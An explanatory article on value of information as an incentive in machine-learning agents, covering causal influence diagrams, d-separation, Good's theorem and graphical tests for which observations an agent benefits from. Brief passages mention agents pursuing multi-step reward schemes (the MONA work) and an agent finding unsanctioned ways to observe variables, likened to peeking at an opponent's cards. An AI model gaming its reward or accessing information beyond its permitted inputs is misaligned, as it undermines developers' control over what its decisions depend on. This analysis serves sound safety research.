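# Value of information as an incentive in machine-learning agents

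## Decisions, observations and causal diagrams

In decision analysis, a variable has value of information if a decision-maker can expect to do better by observing it before choosing. Ronald Howard defined the quantity in 1966, and analysts have since used it to work out how much a seismic survey or a medical test is worth. Since 2019, researchers have also applied it to machine-learning systems. Training a system to score higher also pushes it to use any information that raises the score, which may include an applicant's race or gender, even if nobody wanted decisions to depend on them.

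Saying that a system "has an incentive" to know a variable can mean that access to the variable would raise the best achievable score, that the best possible decision rule depends on the variable, directly or indirectly, or that a particular trained model actually uses it. The first two can be settled mathematically, given a description of the problem, but the third is a claim about one set of learned weights and requires measurement.

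### Decision problems and policies

Shachter gives a small example of a decision problem in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*. Someone is choosing a holiday activity. A long-range weather forecast will arrive before the deposit is due, and their satisfaction with the holiday depends on the activity and the weather. The weather and the forecast are chance variables, which the decision-maker does not set. The activity is the decision. Satisfaction is the utility, the number the decision-maker wants to maximize on average.

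A policy is a rule that gives a decision, or probabilities over decisions, for each combination of observed values. "Beach if the forecast is good, museum if it is bad" is a policy, and so is "beach, whatever the forecast". To compare policies, suppose the weather is fine with probability 0.6 and the forecast is right 80% of the time, in either kind of weather. The beach is worth 10 in fine weather and 0 in bad, and the museum is worth 5 regardless. A traveller who follows the forecast ends up on a sunny beach with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and in the museum with probability 0.44, for an expected utility of 4.8 + 2.2 = 7. Always choosing the beach gives 6, always choosing the museum gives 5, and doing the opposite of the forecast gives 4. Following the forecast is therefore the optimal policy.

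In general notation, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{U} U \;\Big|\; \pi\Big],$$

the expected sum of all the utilities when decisions follow $\pi$, and an optimal policy is any $\pi$ that makes this as large as possible. There can be more than one. If two policies tie for the top value, both are optimal, even when only one of them makes any use of the forecast.

### Drawing the problem

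A causal influence diagram represents such a problem as a graph of nodes and arrows in which no route along the arrows leads back to its start. It has separate kinds of nodes for chance variables, decisions and utilities. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw these as white circles, blue rectangles and yellow octagons, respectively.

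The graph shows only which variables depend directly on which others. Calculating probabilities requires a model, which adds the possible values of each variable and, for every chance and utility node, the probabilities of those values given the nodes with arrows into it. The model leaves out the decision node's probabilities, which the policy supplies. Multiplying all the conditional probabilities together then gives the probability of every possible combination of values. Because the model doesn't specify how the decision is made, an analyst can add or delete an arrow into the decision node without changing the rest of the model.

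Arrows into a decision are called information links, and they differ in meaning from other arrows. In the holiday diagram, the arrow from weather to forecast stands for causal influence, while the arrow from forecast to activity means only that the traveller will have seen the forecast before choosing. Shachter warns against reading information links as showing what the decision "depends upon". A traveller who has wanted to visit the museum for years can see the forecast and ignore it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws information links as dotted arrows to distinguish them from causal ones.

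A missing information link is a strict constraint. The weather has no arrow into the activity, so a policy can vary with the weather only through the forecast. An information link that is present may carry influence once a policy is fixed. For example, under the policy "follow the forecast", a doctored forecast would send the traveller elsewhere. The diagram shows only that such influence is possible, and whether it occurs depends on the policy.

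The remaining arrows are causal. In older influence diagrams, an arrow between two chance variables meant only that knowing one was relevant to knowing the other, and Howard came to prefer the word "relevance" to "influence" for that reason, according to *Appendix B* of the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*. Shachter illustrates the difference with a mission that needs a full fuel tank and a gauge that shows whether the tank is full. An arrow from tank to gauge and an arrow from gauge to tank can represent the same probabilities. But filling the tank moves the needle and provides the fuel the mission needs, while pushing the needle with a finger affects neither the tank nor the mission, so only the arrow from tank to gauge is causally correct.

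Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Agent Incentives* that value of information does not require a causal reading of the diagram. That reading is needed for questions such as "would this applicant have received a different prediction had her race been different?", because they concern a change to the world. For such questions, they replace the conditional probabilities with deterministic functions plus independent random inputs. One can then hold a single applicant's random inputs fixed, change one variable and work out the effects.

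### The grade-prediction diagram

*Agent Incentives* also contains what has become the usual example in this area. A university uses a model to predict the grades of prospective students and admits applicants partly on that basis. The university wants accurate predictions and does not want the system to treat people differently because of gender or race.

In the diagram's main causal chain, race affects which high school a student attends, the high school affects the quality of the education, and the education affects the grade at university. The decision is the predicted grade. Dotted information links run into it from high school and gender, so the predictor's inputs are these two and not race. The utility is accuracy, which has arrows from the actual and predicted grades because it depends on how well they agree.

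Gender has an arrow only to the decision. The predictor receives gender as an input, but gender is assumed to have no effect on schooling or grades in this hypothetical cohort. The predictor does not receive race, but race affects one of the inputs it does receive. These assumptions are not findings about real universities, and a different cohort might well need extra arrows, which could change every conclusion drawn from the diagram.

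### Reading dependence off a graph

D-separation (the d stands for "directional") is a rule for working out from a diagram's arrows alone whether a predictor can learn anything about one variable from another, given what it already knows. It involves tracing the paths between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and checking whether information can get through any of them. Paths are built from three basic patterns.

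In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. Observing the second variable blocks the chain, which means the first then gives no further information about the third. Shachter's example is a stock price on successive days, in a model where tomorrow's price depends only on today's. Yesterday's price helps predict tomorrow's, but not for someone who already knows today's.

In a fork, one variable affects two others. For example, a coin's bias affects every spin of the coin, though the spins do not affect each other. If an observer does not know the bias, a run of heads is a reason to expect more heads. Once the observer knows the exact bias, earlier spins give no further information about later ones. Here too, observing the middle variable blocks the path.

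A collider, where two variables both affect a third, behaves in the opposite way. The course page *Conditional Independence and d-Separation* gives a numerical example in which a floor gets wet if people track in rain or if somebody tests the indoor sprinkler. The two causes are independent, and each has probability 0.3. Until someone looks at the floor, learning whether the sprinkler was tested doesn't change the probability of rain.

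Now someone sees that the floor is wet. The probability of a wet floor was 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the probability of rain rises to 0.3 / 0.51, about 0.59. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 0.30, since the sprinkler would have wet the floor in any case. If they learn instead that the sprinkler was off, it rises to 1, because only rain could have wet the floor. Rain and the sprinkler were independent, but they have become informative about each other. Neither affects the other, but seeing the wet floor rules out the 49% of days on which neither happened, and on the remaining days the absence of one cause guarantees the presence of the other.

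A collider blocks a path until somebody observes it. Observing a consequence of the collider also opens the path, as *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) explains. For example, if staff put out a warning sign when the floor is wet, seeing the sign links rain and sprinkler as seeing the wet floor does, though the link is weaker if the sign is unreliable.

A set of observed variables blocks a path between two variables if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider such that neither it nor anything downstream of it is in the set. The two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise.

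D-separated variables are independent in every model with a given graph, whatever the probabilities, but d-connected variables are only guaranteed to be dependent in at least one such model, and may be independent in the one at hand. Shachter describes a contest in which two coin spins determine a prize, so both spins have arrows into the prize. If both coins are fair and the player wins when they match, the chance of winning is still one half after the player sees one coin. An arrow allows for direct dependence without asserting it, so leaving an arrow out makes a stronger claim about the world than including one.

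In the grade diagram, race and the actual grade are d-connected through high school and education. Observing the high school blocks this path and makes them d-separated. Gender and the actual grade are d-separated even without any observations, because a collider blocks each of the two paths between them, one at accuracy and the other at the predicted grade.

Suppose, though, that a faulty predictor marks women down, and that an auditor looks only at students who received the same predicted grade. To get that prediction despite the penalty, the women must on average have come from stronger schools, so gender helps predict the eventual grade within this group. This happens because the predicted grade is a collider, a variable affected by both gender and school, and the auditor has conditioned on it. If the auditor also accounts for high school, gender is no longer informative. Whether a variable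 is informative therefore depends on which other variables are known, including the decision, and a test for useful observations has to specify them all.

### From giving advice to predicting systems

Howard and Matheson write in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) that influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s and replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. The diagrams were meant partly for computation and partly for talking to clients. The abstract of Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), the reprint of their original paper, describes a diagram that computers can process and people of any technical background can understand. In *From the Guest Editor*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried both pieces, Horvitz (2005) repeats a common saying in the field that decision analysis is more about generating insight than about identifying the action with the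 highest expected utility.

Shachter describes an expensive modelling mistake that would have been hard to overlook on a diagram, where it appears as missing arrows. When companies bid for a contract, the contract's value is a common cause of all the bids, which makes the pattern a fork. A bidder who knows its own bid can therefore still learn about the value from rivals' bids, and a company that wins has some evidence that it overestimated. The accepted model of competitive bidding assumed that rivals' bids added nothing, but this assumption was buried in the mathematics. Analysts found the mistake in 1971, after it had cost oil companies many millions of dollars on leases in the Gulf of Mexico.

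In all this work the diagram represents a person's beliefs, and the optimal policy is a recommendation to that person. In 2019, Everitt and his co-authors instead used diagrams to describe the environment in which a system is trained and the objective that training rewards, which makes the optimal policy a forecast of what the system will do. The mathematics hardly changes, but the forecast is wrong if the trained model departs from the optimal policy, whereas a recommendation can still be right if the person ignores it.

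Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) write in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that incentive analysis predicts behaviour "(imperfectly)" and assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. Someone who has never read a chess program's code can still expect it to go after its opponent's queen. The same reasoning is much less reliable for a weak program, and a network that has seen too little data, or that stopped training early, may miss useful inputs or rely on useless ones.

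That weakness is partly offset in machine learning, because developers write a system's objective and choose its inputs. Everitt and colleagues argued in 2019 that two of the things the analysis needs are therefore already known, whereas an outsider often cannot find out what a university's admissions office is trying to achieve. The causal relations among the other variables are harder to establish. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the analysis requires knowing them, and that a graph cannot show how strong one incentive is relative to another.

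Researchers have kept using these diagrams. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a way to train reinforcement-learning agents so that they do not pursue multi-step schemes for reward, uses them to prove which future states an agent has an incentive to control. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and also defines arrows into a decision as the information the agent has access to.

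### What counts as one decision

The basic theory covers diagrams with a single decision node. According to Everitt and colleagues, one node is enough to represent supervised learning, bandits and the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process.

The grade predictor is an example of supervised learning, the simplest case. The decision is the output for one example, the information links are the input features, and the policy is the function that training produces. The number of predictions does not matter as long as no prediction affects the next example. A contextual bandit is similar, except that the system picks an action and receives the reward for only that action. An example is a news site that chooses one headline for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks, provided that today's headline does not affect tomorrow's visitor.

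A Markov decision process is different because each action changes the state in which the agent acts next. To treat the process as one decision, the analyst models the agent as choosing its whole policy before the first step. Every state the policy can affect is then downstream of the decision, so the analyst cannot ask what it would be worth to observe such a state before deciding. An arrow from the state back to the decision would create a loop, which the diagrams forbid. Shachter notes the same obstacle in medicine, where one cannot ask what it would be worth to know, before choosing a treatment, whether the patient will recover, because recovery depends on the treatment.

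Another way is to analyse one action at a time. If the rules for all later actions are fixed in advance, those actions become ordinary chance variables and a single decision remains. *MONA* uses one such diagram for each action. Its conclusions therefore depend on the later behaviour the analyst assumed.

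## What it means for information to have value

In the holiday example, a traveller who follows the forecast has an expected utility of 7. Without a forecast, the best plan is to book the beach, which has an expected utility of 6. The forecast is therefore worth 1 to this traveller.

When Ronald Howard introduced the idea in 1966, he expressed the value as a price, the most that a decision-maker should pay to make an observation before choosing. If utility is just money, this price equals the gain in expected utility. For someone averse to risk the two can differ, and an analyst has to find the price at which buying the information leaves that person no better off. Research on machine-learning systems skips the price and uses the gain itself. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, give a definition that amounts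 to

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = V^*(M_{X \to D}) - V^*(M_{X \not\to D}).$$

Here $M_{X \to D}$ is the model with an information link from $X$ to the decision $D$, $M_{X \not\to D}$ is the same model without that link, and $V^*$ is the expected utility of an optimal policy.

Each term uses its own best policy. The 6 comes from always booking the beach, the best policy without a forecast. A traveller who kept following the forecast after it was scrambled would average 5.56, a loss of 1.44 rather than 1. Some feature-importance scores scramble an input to a fixed model in the same way, so they measure something other than value of information.

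Everitt and colleagues call an observation "material" if the agent already has it and removing it would lower $V^*$. A variable the agent does not yet observe has value of information if it would be material once a link from it to the agent's decision was added.

### Perfect and imperfect information

Suppose the traveller could learn the weather itself before booking. They would choose the beach in fine weather and the museum in bad, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. This is 2 more than they could expect without any information, and analysts call that gain the value of perfect information. The forecast gives imperfect information about the weather and is worth 1. No forecast can be worth more than knowing the weather itself. The same formula gives both values, and the only change is that the information link starts at the forecast in one case and at the weather in the other.

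The value of the forecast depends on its reliability. If it is right with probability $r$, following it gives $3 + 5r$, which beats the beach's 6 only when $r$ is above 0.6. A forecast that is right 55% of the time has no value, even though it carries some information. When it predicts bad weather, the probability of fine weather drops from 0.60 to about 0.55. The beach is the better choice at any probability above 0.5, so the traveller books the beach whatever the forecast.

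### Why the value cannot be negative

An agent that observes $X$ can ignore it, so every policy available without $X$ is also available with $X$. The maximum over the larger set of policies cannot be lower than the maximum over the smaller one, so $\mathrm{VoI}(X) \geq 0$.

I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that also shows where any gain comes from. In the holiday example, it amounts to splitting the expected utility of each activity according to the forecast that arrives:

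| | Good forecast | Bad forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Museum | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Best choice for each forecast | 4.8 | 2.2 | 7 |

Someone without the forecast has to pick one row and take its total. Someone with the forecast can pick the larger entry in each column. If $f(j,k)$ is the entry for action $j$ and observation $k$, Good's proof rests on the inequality

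$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

The two sides are equal only if the same action is best, or tied for best, after every possible observation. The 55% forecast meets this condition because it never makes the museum the better choice.

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The bettor can work out the probability of a win given only who the jockey is, or given everything they know about the race. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second figure if each is correct relative to its evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility, provided the evidence is free.

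The result was not new. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and that Leonard Savage proved the theorem in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Frank Ramsey had proved it before either of them. His proof is in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a two-page note that Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986, more than half a century after Ramsey's death.

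Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* studied the more general question of when one signal is better than another. It called a signal more informative if a decision-maker can use it to attain any level of risk that the other signal allows, whatever the losses at stake. This holds whenever the other signal could be produced by adding random noise to the first. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that the two conditions are equivalent, removing an earlier restriction to signals with finitely many outcomes. The forecast is the weather with 20% noise, so knowing the weather is at least as good as having the forecast, whatever a traveller likes doing on holiday. Seeing nothing is the extreme case, a signal that is entirely noise. Any other signal is at least as good as that, which gives the non-negativity result.

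The theorem implies that refusing to look at applicants' sex can never raise the expected value of whatever an employer is maximizing, and may lower it. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, discusses this apparent conflict between using all one's evidence and political demands not to discriminate. But the theorem concerns only the utility in the calculation, so if that utility leaves out fairness, the theorem gives no reason to think fairness matters less than the lost utility.

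### When information can hurt

The two-line proof assumes that adding the information link leaves the rest of the model unchanged, which doesn't always hold. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* includes a case adapted from Bradley and Steele (2016) in which someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and could first read a summary that names the villain. They prefer the novel for its suspense, which the summary would spoil. Even if they disregarded the summary when choosing, knowing the ending would still change the value of reading the novel.

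The proof also assumes that the agent has definite probabilities and maximizes expected utility. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extended Good's result to agents that revise their beliefs on uncertain evidence, such as a colour seen in poor light. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result fails, under plausible decision rules, for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

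The guarantee more often fails because other people react. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives an example in which identical people trade claims to corn. Each has 100 units now and next year will have either 200, with probability 0.6, or 80, with probability 0.4. Before next year's state is known, a claim to one unit in the good state costs 0.3 units of present corn, and one in the bad state costs 0.5.

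Suppose one person secretly learns that the good state is coming. They can sell their claims to 80 units in the bad state for 40 units of present corn, and use it to buy claims to another 133 units in the good state. If they learn that the bad state is coming, they can make the opposite trade. Before they learn the state, the prospect of this private knowledge raises their expected utility from 9.537 to 10.210. If everybody learns the state at once, prices adjust immediately and nobody gains from trading, so expected utility stays at 9.537 and the information has no value to the community as a whole.

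Public information can also do harm. Hirshleifer argued that risk-averse people would pay an outsider not to reveal the state of the world before they trade. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 units of corn only in a wet year and another harvests 100 units only in a dry year. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the corn they end up with. If they agree in advance to share the harvest, each gets 50 units for certain and a utility of about 7.1. If someone announces the weather before they agree, the farmer with the harvest has no reason to share it. Each farmer then has an even chance of 100 units or none, for an expected utility of 5. Neither can avoid this loss by ignoring the announcement, because the other can still act on it.

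Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) cite Schlee's 2001 result that public information has negative value in certain economies where people share risks, but they also find classes of industries in which its value is positive.

Information can hurt its owner even when nobody else learns the fact itself. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) give the example of games where moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first move. Suppose two shops are each deciding whether to expand. If only one expands, it earns 3 and the other earns 1. If neither expands, they earn 2 each, and if both expand, they earn nothing. When they decide at the same time, one equilibrium is for each to expand with probability one half, and each expects to earn 1.5.

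Now suppose the second shop sees the first shop's decision before making its own. If the first shop doesn't know this, it still expands half the time, and the second shop can choose the best response each time, for an expected payoff of 2. If the first shop does know, it expands because it can count on the second shop to stay small, and the second shop earns 1. Seeing the decision is therefore worth 0.5 to the second shop if the first shop doesn't know about it, and −0.5 if it does.

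Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that information should be valued within one larger game that includes the situations with and without it, rather than by comparing the equilibria of two separate games. In the larger game, a player whose information alone improves cannot do worse in equilibrium. On this view, the second shop loses because the first shop's behaviour changes, not because of anything it learns. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identified a class of interactions in which more information benefits everyone, with Blackwell's single decision-maker as a special case.

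A grade predictor is in the single-agent case as long as applicants don't respond to how it works. If they learned that it used their high school, some might change schools, and high school might then be a weaker indicator of their education. The predictor could end up less accurate than if it had never used high school at all.

### One attribute, three rewards

Even for a single agent in a fixed environment, the value of observing a variable depends on what the agent maximizes. Suppose an agent predicts a binary outcome $Y$, such as whether a student passes a course. Its only possible input is an attribute $A$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.6 when $A = 0$ and 0.8 when $A = 1$, so the overall probability is 0.7.

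If the reward is classification accuracy, the predictor guesses 0 or 1 and scores a point when it is right. Without $A$, it should always guess 1, and it will be right 70% of the time. With $A$, it should still guess 1 for both groups, and it will be right 60% of the time for one and 80% for the other. That averages to 70%, so $A$ has no value under this reward.

Next, suppose the predictor reports a number and its loss is the squared difference between that number and the outcome. Without $A$, its best report is 0.7, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With $A$, its best report is 0.6 for one group and 0.8 for the other, for expected losses of 0.24 and 0.16. The average is 0.20, so $A$ is now worth 0.01.

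Under log loss, the predictor reports a probability, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Its best reports are again 0.7 without $A$, and 0.6 or 0.8 with it. Observing $A$ lowers the expected loss from about 0.611 to 0.587, so $A$ is worth about 0.024 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the probability for $A = 0$ is 0.4 instead of 0.6.

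| Reward | Score or loss without A | Score or loss with A | Value of A | Value of A with 0.4 in place of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Squared error | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.024 | 0.086 |

With 0.4, the best guess for the first group changes from 1 to 0. Accuracy is now 60% without $A$ and 70% with it. $A$ was already informative about the outcome, but it became valuable for accuracy only when it could change the classifier's guess.

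The difference comes from the shape of the loss. For each reward, the lowest achievable expected loss is a function of the probability $p$ that $Y = 1$. It is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ for accuracy (counting errors), $p(1-p)$ for squared error, and $-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ for log loss. Learning $A$ replaces a probability of 0.7 with an equal chance of 0.6 or 0.8, so the value of $A$ is the height of the curve at 0.7 minus the average of its heights at 0.6 and 0.8. The curves for squared error and log loss bend everywhere, so there is always a gap. The curve for accuracy is a straight line between 0.5 and 1, so there is no gap. If the probabilities are instead spread to 0.4 and 0.8, they lie on either side of a kink in the accuracy curve at 0.5, and there is a gap.

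All three functions are concave, meaning that they never lie below a straight line joining two of their points. Their concavity also shows that the values cannot be negative. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* credits DeGroot (1962) with the general result that one signal is at least as informative as another exactly when it lowers expected uncertainty at least as much for every concave measure of uncertainty.

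Many pairs of signals have no such ranking, so which one is more useful depends on the reward. Suppose a second attribute $B$ is present in 10% of cases. The outcome has probability 0.43 when $B$ is present and 0.73 when it is absent, which again gives 0.7 overall. When predictions are scored by accuracy, $B$ is worth 0.014 because its presence reverses the best guess, while $A$ is worth nothing. When they are scored by squared error, $A$ is worth 0.010 and $B$ about 0.008.

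This matters for classifiers because developers often train them on log loss but report accuracy. In the original example, a developer who compared accuracy with and without $A$ would conclude that $A$ was useless to the system, even though training would still reward the system for using it.

### Formulas for log loss and squared error

The same calculations work for any outcome $Y$, any candidate variable $X$ and any set of existing observations $Z$, provided that the prediction does not affect the outcome.

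Under log loss, suppose the predictor has seen $Z = z$ and reports a distribution $q$ over outcomes, where the true distribution is $p$. Its expected loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid z)\ln q(y) \;=\; H(Y \mid Z = z) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of the uncertainty that remains, and no report can change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. The best report is therefore the true conditional distribution, and the lowest achievable loss is the average remaining entropy, $H(Y \mid Z)$. Observing $X$ as well lowers this to $H(Y \mid X, Z)$, so

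$$\mathrm{VoI}_{\log}(X) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z) = I(X; Y \mid Z).$$

The quantity on the right is the conditional mutual information, the standard measure of how much $X$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $Z$. It is zero if and only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, so under log loss, $X$ has value exactly when it adds information about $Y$ beyond what $Z$ provides.

Under squared error, the expected loss from reporting a number $d$ is

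$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - d)^2 \mid Z = z\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z = z) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = z] - d\big)^2.$$

The best report is the conditional mean, which removes the second term and leaves the variance. The value of $X$ is the expected drop in that variance:

$$\mathrm{VoI}_{\mathrm{sq}}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z)] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X, Z)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]\big)^2\Big].$$

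The second equality follows from the law of total variance and expresses the value as the average squared change in the prediction. In the example with 0.6 and 0.8, learning $A$ moves the prediction up or down by 0.1, so the value is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. With 0.4 and 0.8, the prediction moves by 0.2, so the value is 0.04.

For a binary outcome, the mean determines the whole distribution, so a variable that has value under log loss also has value under squared error. With more than two outcomes, a variable can have value under log loss but none under squared error. Suppose $A$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $Y$ is equally likely to be −1 or 1 when $A = 0$ and equally likely to be −3 or 3 when $A = 1$. The mean of $Y$ is zero in both cases, so $A$ has no value under squared error. Under log loss, $A$ is worth $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, because knowing it narrows four equally likely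 outcomes to two.

### Why values do not add up

Two variables can be worthless separately but valuable together. In Shachter's contest, the player wins if two fair coins match. Seeing only one coin doesn't help someone predict the result, so it has no value under any of the three rewards. Seeing both raises accuracy from 50% to 100%.

The same construction works with any number of variables, and Van Merwijk and colleagues use it in a proof. The agent earns a point for matching a hidden bit, which it can work out only by combining all of its observations. Each observation therefore has value only if the agent also has all the others.

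Variables can also duplicate each other. If a database contains two copies of a useful attribute, either copy has the full value to a predictor that has neither, but no value to a predictor that already has the other. Adding their separate values would count the same information twice.

For any two variables $X_1$ and $X_2$, there is a sum that always works, as long as each value takes account of the observations that came before:

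$$\mathrm{VoI}(X_1, X_2) = \mathrm{VoI}(X_1) + \mathrm{VoI}(X_2 \text{ once } X_1 \text{ is observed}).$$

In the two-coin example, with value measured by accuracy, the first coin adds 0 and the second adds 0.5. With duplicate attributes, the first adds the full value and the second adds nothing. Reversing the order gives the same total, though it can change how much each variable appears to contribute.

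The value of a variable depends on which other inputs the agent has. In the grade-prediction diagram, race could have value to a predictor with no other inputs, but it has none to a predictor that already sees the applicant's high school. For the same reason, a developer can't show that a group of inputs is useless by removing them one at a time. If two inputs duplicate the same attribute, removing either one makes no difference while the other remains, even if removing both would.

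## Adding a hypothetical edge: the test for one decision

Calculating a value of information requires a complete model, with numbers for every probability and payoff. Developers seldom have all of these, but they may know which variables affect which others. For a problem with a single decision, that is enough to identify variables whose value of information must be zero. Developers draw a hypothetical information link from a variable to the decision, as if the agent could observe that variable, and then check for d-separation.

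### The procedure

The test of a variable $X$ for a decision $D$ has four steps.

1. Check that $X$ is not downstream of $D$. If it is, the test does not apply.
2. Add an information link from $X$ to $D$ if the diagram lacks one.
3. Mark $D$ and all its observations other than $X$ as known.
4. Check whether $X$ is d-connected to any utility downstream of $D$, given the marked nodes. If it is, $X$ can have value of information. Otherwise its value is zero.

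The first step rules out loops. If $D$ affects $X$, a link from $X$ back to $D$ would make the decision depend on its own consequences.

The new link creates a path from $X$ through $D$ to the utility, and marking $D$ blocks it. The path needs to be blocked because it shows only that the agent could let its decision vary with $X$, which is also true of an irrelevant variable such as a die roll. Marking $D$ also opens paths on which $D$ is a collider, but each of these continues through another observation, which is marked too and blocks the path. The new link therefore never changes the result of step 4. Its purpose is to define the comparison between an agent that sees $X$ and one that doesn't.

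Marking the other observations limits the test to what $X$ would add to them. The test considers only downstream utilities because an agent cannot use information about a payoff it cannot affect. For example, learning a football score early does not help a traveller choose a holiday, even if the traveller also cares about the result.

The test is easiest to do by hand if you work backwards from the utility, using rules that Everitt and colleagues gave in 2019. A route starts at a utility downstream of $D$ and moves against the arrows, stopping at any marked node. At an unmarked node, it can also turn round and follow the arrows forward. A forward route that meets a marked node has to turn back there. If any such route reaches $X$, then $X$ passes. Shachter called an earlier version of this method "Bayes ball" because of the way the routes bounce.

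### What a fitness tracker needs to know

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a machine-learning system recommends how many calories a user should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility, which depends on the recommendation and on physical activity. The system cannot measure activity directly, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker and a noisy estimate of walking distance that the tracker derives from the step count alone.

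Physical activity passes the test. It has an arrow straight into fitness, and no observation can block a path with nothing in the middle.

The step count also passes the test. A path runs from it back to activity and on to fitness, and this path is open because it forks at activity, which the system does not observe.

The estimated walking distance fails the test because every path from it to fitness goes through the step count or the recommendation, and both block the path. The estimate carries information about activity, but the step count already contains all of it. If the system observed only the estimate, the estimate would pass. If the system could observe activity itself, the step count would fail.

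Other versions of the diagram include the tracker's firmware, the tracker's designer and the user's dirty gym clothes. The firmware affects the step count but not activity, and it can affect fitness only through the recommendation. It still passes the test because the system has observed the step count, which is a collider between firmware and activity. A reading of 15,000 steps is weaker evidence of exercise if the firmware counts every step twice. The designer affects the firmware and so passes for the same reason, unless the system already knows the firmware. Dirty gym clothes pass because they are evidence of activity that the step count may have missed, for instance if the user took the tracker off at the gym.

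In the grade-prediction diagram, the predictor already observes gender and high school, so we don't need to add a link. To test gender, we mark the predicted grade and high school. One path runs from gender through the predicted grade to accuracy, and the marked prediction blocks it. Another runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, then through education and the actual grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so marking it opens the path at that point, but the marked high school blocks it. Gender therefore fails the test. To test high school, we mark the predicted grade and gender instead. The path from high school through education and the actual grade to accuracy contains no marked nodes, so high school passes.

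A positive value means slightly different things for observed and unobserved variables. If the agent observes a variable with positive value, every optimal policy must use it, since otherwise the agent could do equally well without the link. If the agent does not observe the variable, positive value means only that access would help. The agent may then infer the variable from what it can see, as the calorie system partly infers activity from steps. If the diagram only approximates reality, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a poker player peeking at an opponent's cards.

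### The theorem

An observation that passes the test is called requisite, a term that Everitt and colleagues take from Lauritzen and Nilsson. Write $Z$ for the agent's observations other than $X$, and $W$ for the utilities downstream of $D$. Then $X$ is nonrequisite when

$$W \perp X \mid D, Z,$$

where $\perp$ stands for d-separation.

A model, with all its probabilities filled in, may have value of information for $X$. A graph *admits* value of information for $X$ if at least one model with that graph has it. Theorem 9 in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues states that a single-decision diagram admits value of information for a variable $X$ that is not downstream of $D$ if and only if $X$ is a requisite observation once the link from $X$ to $D$ is in place.

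The "only if" half means the test is sound, so a variable that fails it has no value in any model. The "if" half means the test is complete, so every variable that passes has value in at least one model.

### Why an agent can ignore nonrequisite observations

Soundness follows from what d-separation guarantees about probabilities. Let $z$ stand for the values of the other observations, and $U$ for the total of the downstream utilities. If $X$ is nonrequisite, then for any decision $d$ and any two values $x$ and $x'$ that can occur with $z$,

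$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, z, x] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, z, x'].$$

A decision that is best when $X = x$ is therefore also best when $X = x'$. The agent can choose one best decision for each $z$ and use it whatever the value of $X$. This policy is optimal and doesn't need the link from $X$. The other utilities don't matter because the decision doesn't affect them.

The proof shows that at least one optimal policy ignores a nonrequisite observation, but other optimal policies may still use it. If two predicted grades were equally good for some applicant, a predictor could use gender to choose between them and still be optimal.

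Everitt and colleagues also prove that a single policy can ignore all the nonrequisite observations at once and remain optimal. This needs its own argument because an agent with two copies of a useful attribute can ignore either copy but not both. If the attribute has arrows to both copies and to the outcome, each copy has an open path to the outcome through the attribute, so both pass the graphical test. More generally, an open path from the utility to a pair of observations must reach one of them first, and that one will pass even with the other marked, so the two cannot both fail if the pair matters.

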